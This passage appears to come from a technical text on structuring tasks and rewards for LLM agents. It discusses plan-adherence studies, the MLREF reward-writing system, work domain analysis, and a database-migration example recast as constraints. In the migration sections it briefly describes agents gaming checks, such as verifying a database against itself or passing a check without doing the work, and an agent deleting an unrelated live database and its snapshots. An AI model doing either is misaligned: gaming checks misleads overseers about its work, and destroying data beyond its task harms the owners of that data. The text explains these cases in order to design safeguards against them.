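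### Plans that agents declare and then abandon

An agent may also ignore its own breakdown of the task. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. A program checked whether each run carried out the plan's steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. The tasks were simulated housework, software repair and two sets of web tasks.

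On housework, software repair and one set of web tasks, agents kept the declared order in only 22% to 45% of runs for eight of the nine combinations of model and task set, and in 12% for the ninth. Each model did better on the other web tasks. In housework, agents kept the order in 37% to 50% of runs when the plan had four or five steps, in 5% to 21% when it had six or seven, and almost never when it was longer. Part of this decline occurs because a longer plan offers more chances to miss a step.

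The exact percentages are uncertain. Two people who judged 100 of the housework runs agreed only modestly with each other (a kappa of 0.35), and the program's judgments matched theirs to about the same degree.

Oota and colleagues then built software that enforced the plan's structure. In the hierarchical version, a coordinator divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers. Compared with only showing the agent its plan, this raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 48% to 84% on housework and from 36% to 44% on software repair. A version that tried several plans and kept the best run reached 92% on housework, but it had more attempts. The best structure depended on the model and the type of task. They found little sign that choosing a structure for each task would beat retrying the single best one.

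The agent could succeed without completing its plan. The hierarchical version with DeepSeek-V4 finished every step of its plan in 37% of housework tasks, while its success rate was 84%. A progress signal that counted those steps equally would have scored many successful runs as incomplete.

Another language model scored the housework plans from 0 to 3, but the scores correlated only weakly with success (never stronger than 0.18). With Qwen3.6, the approach whose plans scored lowest on average (1.94) had the highest success rate (79%). Most approaches averaged above 2.4, which left little variation to correlate with success. Even so, an expert's approval of a draft HTA is weak evidence that an agent will do well with it, and practice runs are a better test.

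### Asking for rewards without fixed stages

Some designers avoid stages on purpose. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write rewards for simulated robots. Before writing any code, the model must consider what counts as success, which behaviors might lead there and how a robot might seem to make progress without finishing. The prompt tells it not to assume that the task has well-defined stages or that the movement has to look smooth or human, on the grounds that success may come from aggressive, unstable or surprising movements. For example, if the model assumes that a robot must grasp an object before moving it, a robot that discovers how to push the object into place may earn less reward.

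MLREF builds each reward as a weighted sum of small pieces of code:

reward = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_K m_K

Each piece m covers one aspect of the task, such as distance or speed, and has a weight w. The system keeps the pieces that work, revises the others, and returns to an earlier set if performance falls. The weights depend partly on the model's assessment and partly on how closely each piece's reward followed the robot's performance in training.

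Liu and colleagues compared it with two other systems that write rewards, Eureka and RF-Agent, using similar amounts of training:

| Tasks | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF | Tasks on which MLREF was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (normalized score) | 2.135 | 2.625 | 3.288 | 4 of 7 |
| Manipulation (average performance) | 0.664 | 0.651 | 0.708 | 2 of 10 |

On the locomotion scale, 0 is the result with a sparse reward and 1 is the result with a human-written reward. All three systems therefore beat the human-written rewards on average.

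The results on tasks with an obvious order were mixed. On stacking blocks, MLREF scored 0.313 and the better of the other two methods scored 0.139. On grasping and placing an object, however, MLREF scored 0.475, below Eureka's 0.710. Scores on both tasks varied widely between training runs.

None of this shows that the instruction about stages helped. In a test on three tasks, removing all the model's preparatory analysis reduced performance to 53% of the full system's on average, but this also removed its analysis of earlier training results. By contrast, RDA, the system that taught a humanoid to push a package, divided its tasks, and its success rate rose. A developer would have to run MLREF with and without that one instruction to find out whether it affects performance.

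The case for letting an agent choose its own steps is also stronger for simulated robots than for migrations. A simulated robot can try again after dropping a block, but an agent that appears to finish a migration in an unexpected way may have found a way to pass the check without completing the work.

### Work domain analysis

Human factors has an alternative to dividing a task into stages. Work domain analysis, which Jens Rasmussen and colleagues developed at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, describes what the work has to achieve, what limits apply and what resources are available, without describing any particular task, worker or sequence of actions. It suits work in which people have to adapt to conditions nobody planned for.

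The analyst arranges the description in five levels. The levels above any given level show why something is there, and the levels below show how the work gets done.

| Level | What it describes | Example from the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Customers can place orders, and the company can find its records |
| Abstract function | Priorities and laws that govern the work | Keep every record, limit time offline, limit cost |
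| Generalized function | General processes | Storing, copying, comparing and serving records |
| Physical function | What each component can do | The old database can read, write and delete |
| Physical form | Layout and condition | Addresses, disk sizes and access permissions |

Work domain analysis is the first phase of a framework called cognitive work analysis. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025), which applies the framework to children's use of chatbots, describes a later phase called strategies analysis. This phase identifies the different ways people can do a task as conditions change, which a single list of stages tends to omit.

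*Performance Analysis Technique* (Ashraf, Jei and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining HTA with Rasmussen's five levels to study procedures in industries such as oil and gas. The aim is to find where the work people actually do differs from what the procedures describe.

### The migration as a set of constraints

The second level of the table suggests constraints that apply whatever route the agent takes:

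1. Never delete data unless every record in it has a verified copy that the same command will leave intact.
2. Every order that a customer places reaches the database that the application uses.
3. The application is never offline for more than an hour.

The agent earns a reward of 1 if the application runs on a complete and accurate new database, the old one is gone, and the agent has broken no constraint. The next table compares this reward with the version that uses stages, including its reward machine.

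| What the agent does | Stages | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the five stages correctly | Rewards progress and completion | Rewards completion |
| Stops after a sound copy | Can give partial credit | Gives no reward, but forbids nothing |
| Copies each change as it happens, so the application stays online | Forbids it, because the plan starts by blocking changes | Allows it |
| Skips the backup but makes an accurate copy | Forbids it | Allows it, unless the company requires two copies |
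| Deletes the old database after the new one has changed since the check | Allows it, unless the developer adds a way back to copying | Forbids it, because the copy no longer matches |
| Deletes an unrelated live database during the clean-up | Doesn't cover it | Forbids it if no verified copy would survive |

The last row describes Grigorev's accident. Someone listing the stages for moving one website would have had no reason to mention the course platform, but the first constraint applies to any data the agent might delete. Its final clause also rules out relying on copies like the automatic snapshots, which the same command deleted.

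The constraints work only if their terms are well defined. If "verified" means "has a clean report", an agent can still satisfy them by comparing the old database with itself before deleting it. The company needs Maria's criteria in either version. It also has to decide whether one surviving copy is enough, which nobody had asked before because the backup stage settled it.

The larger weakness is that constraints don't measure progress. An agent that does nothing breaks none of them, and the only reward is an outcome reward. The developer can reduce this problem with a measure that doesn't depend on the route:

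progress = records with a verified copy in the new database ÷ records the company has to keep

If 150,000 of 200,000 records have verified copies, progress is 0.75, whether the agent copied them in one go or table by table. The number falls if the agent later damages some of the copies. It doesn't cover switching the application to the new database, which would need its own measure, such as the share of orders that arrive there.

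A developer can also keep the stages but use them only to define the potential function for reward shaping. The company's permission system then enforces the first constraint whenever the agent tries to delete anything. An agent that finds a better route loses no reward in the long run by taking it, but it still can't delete the old database without a verified copy.
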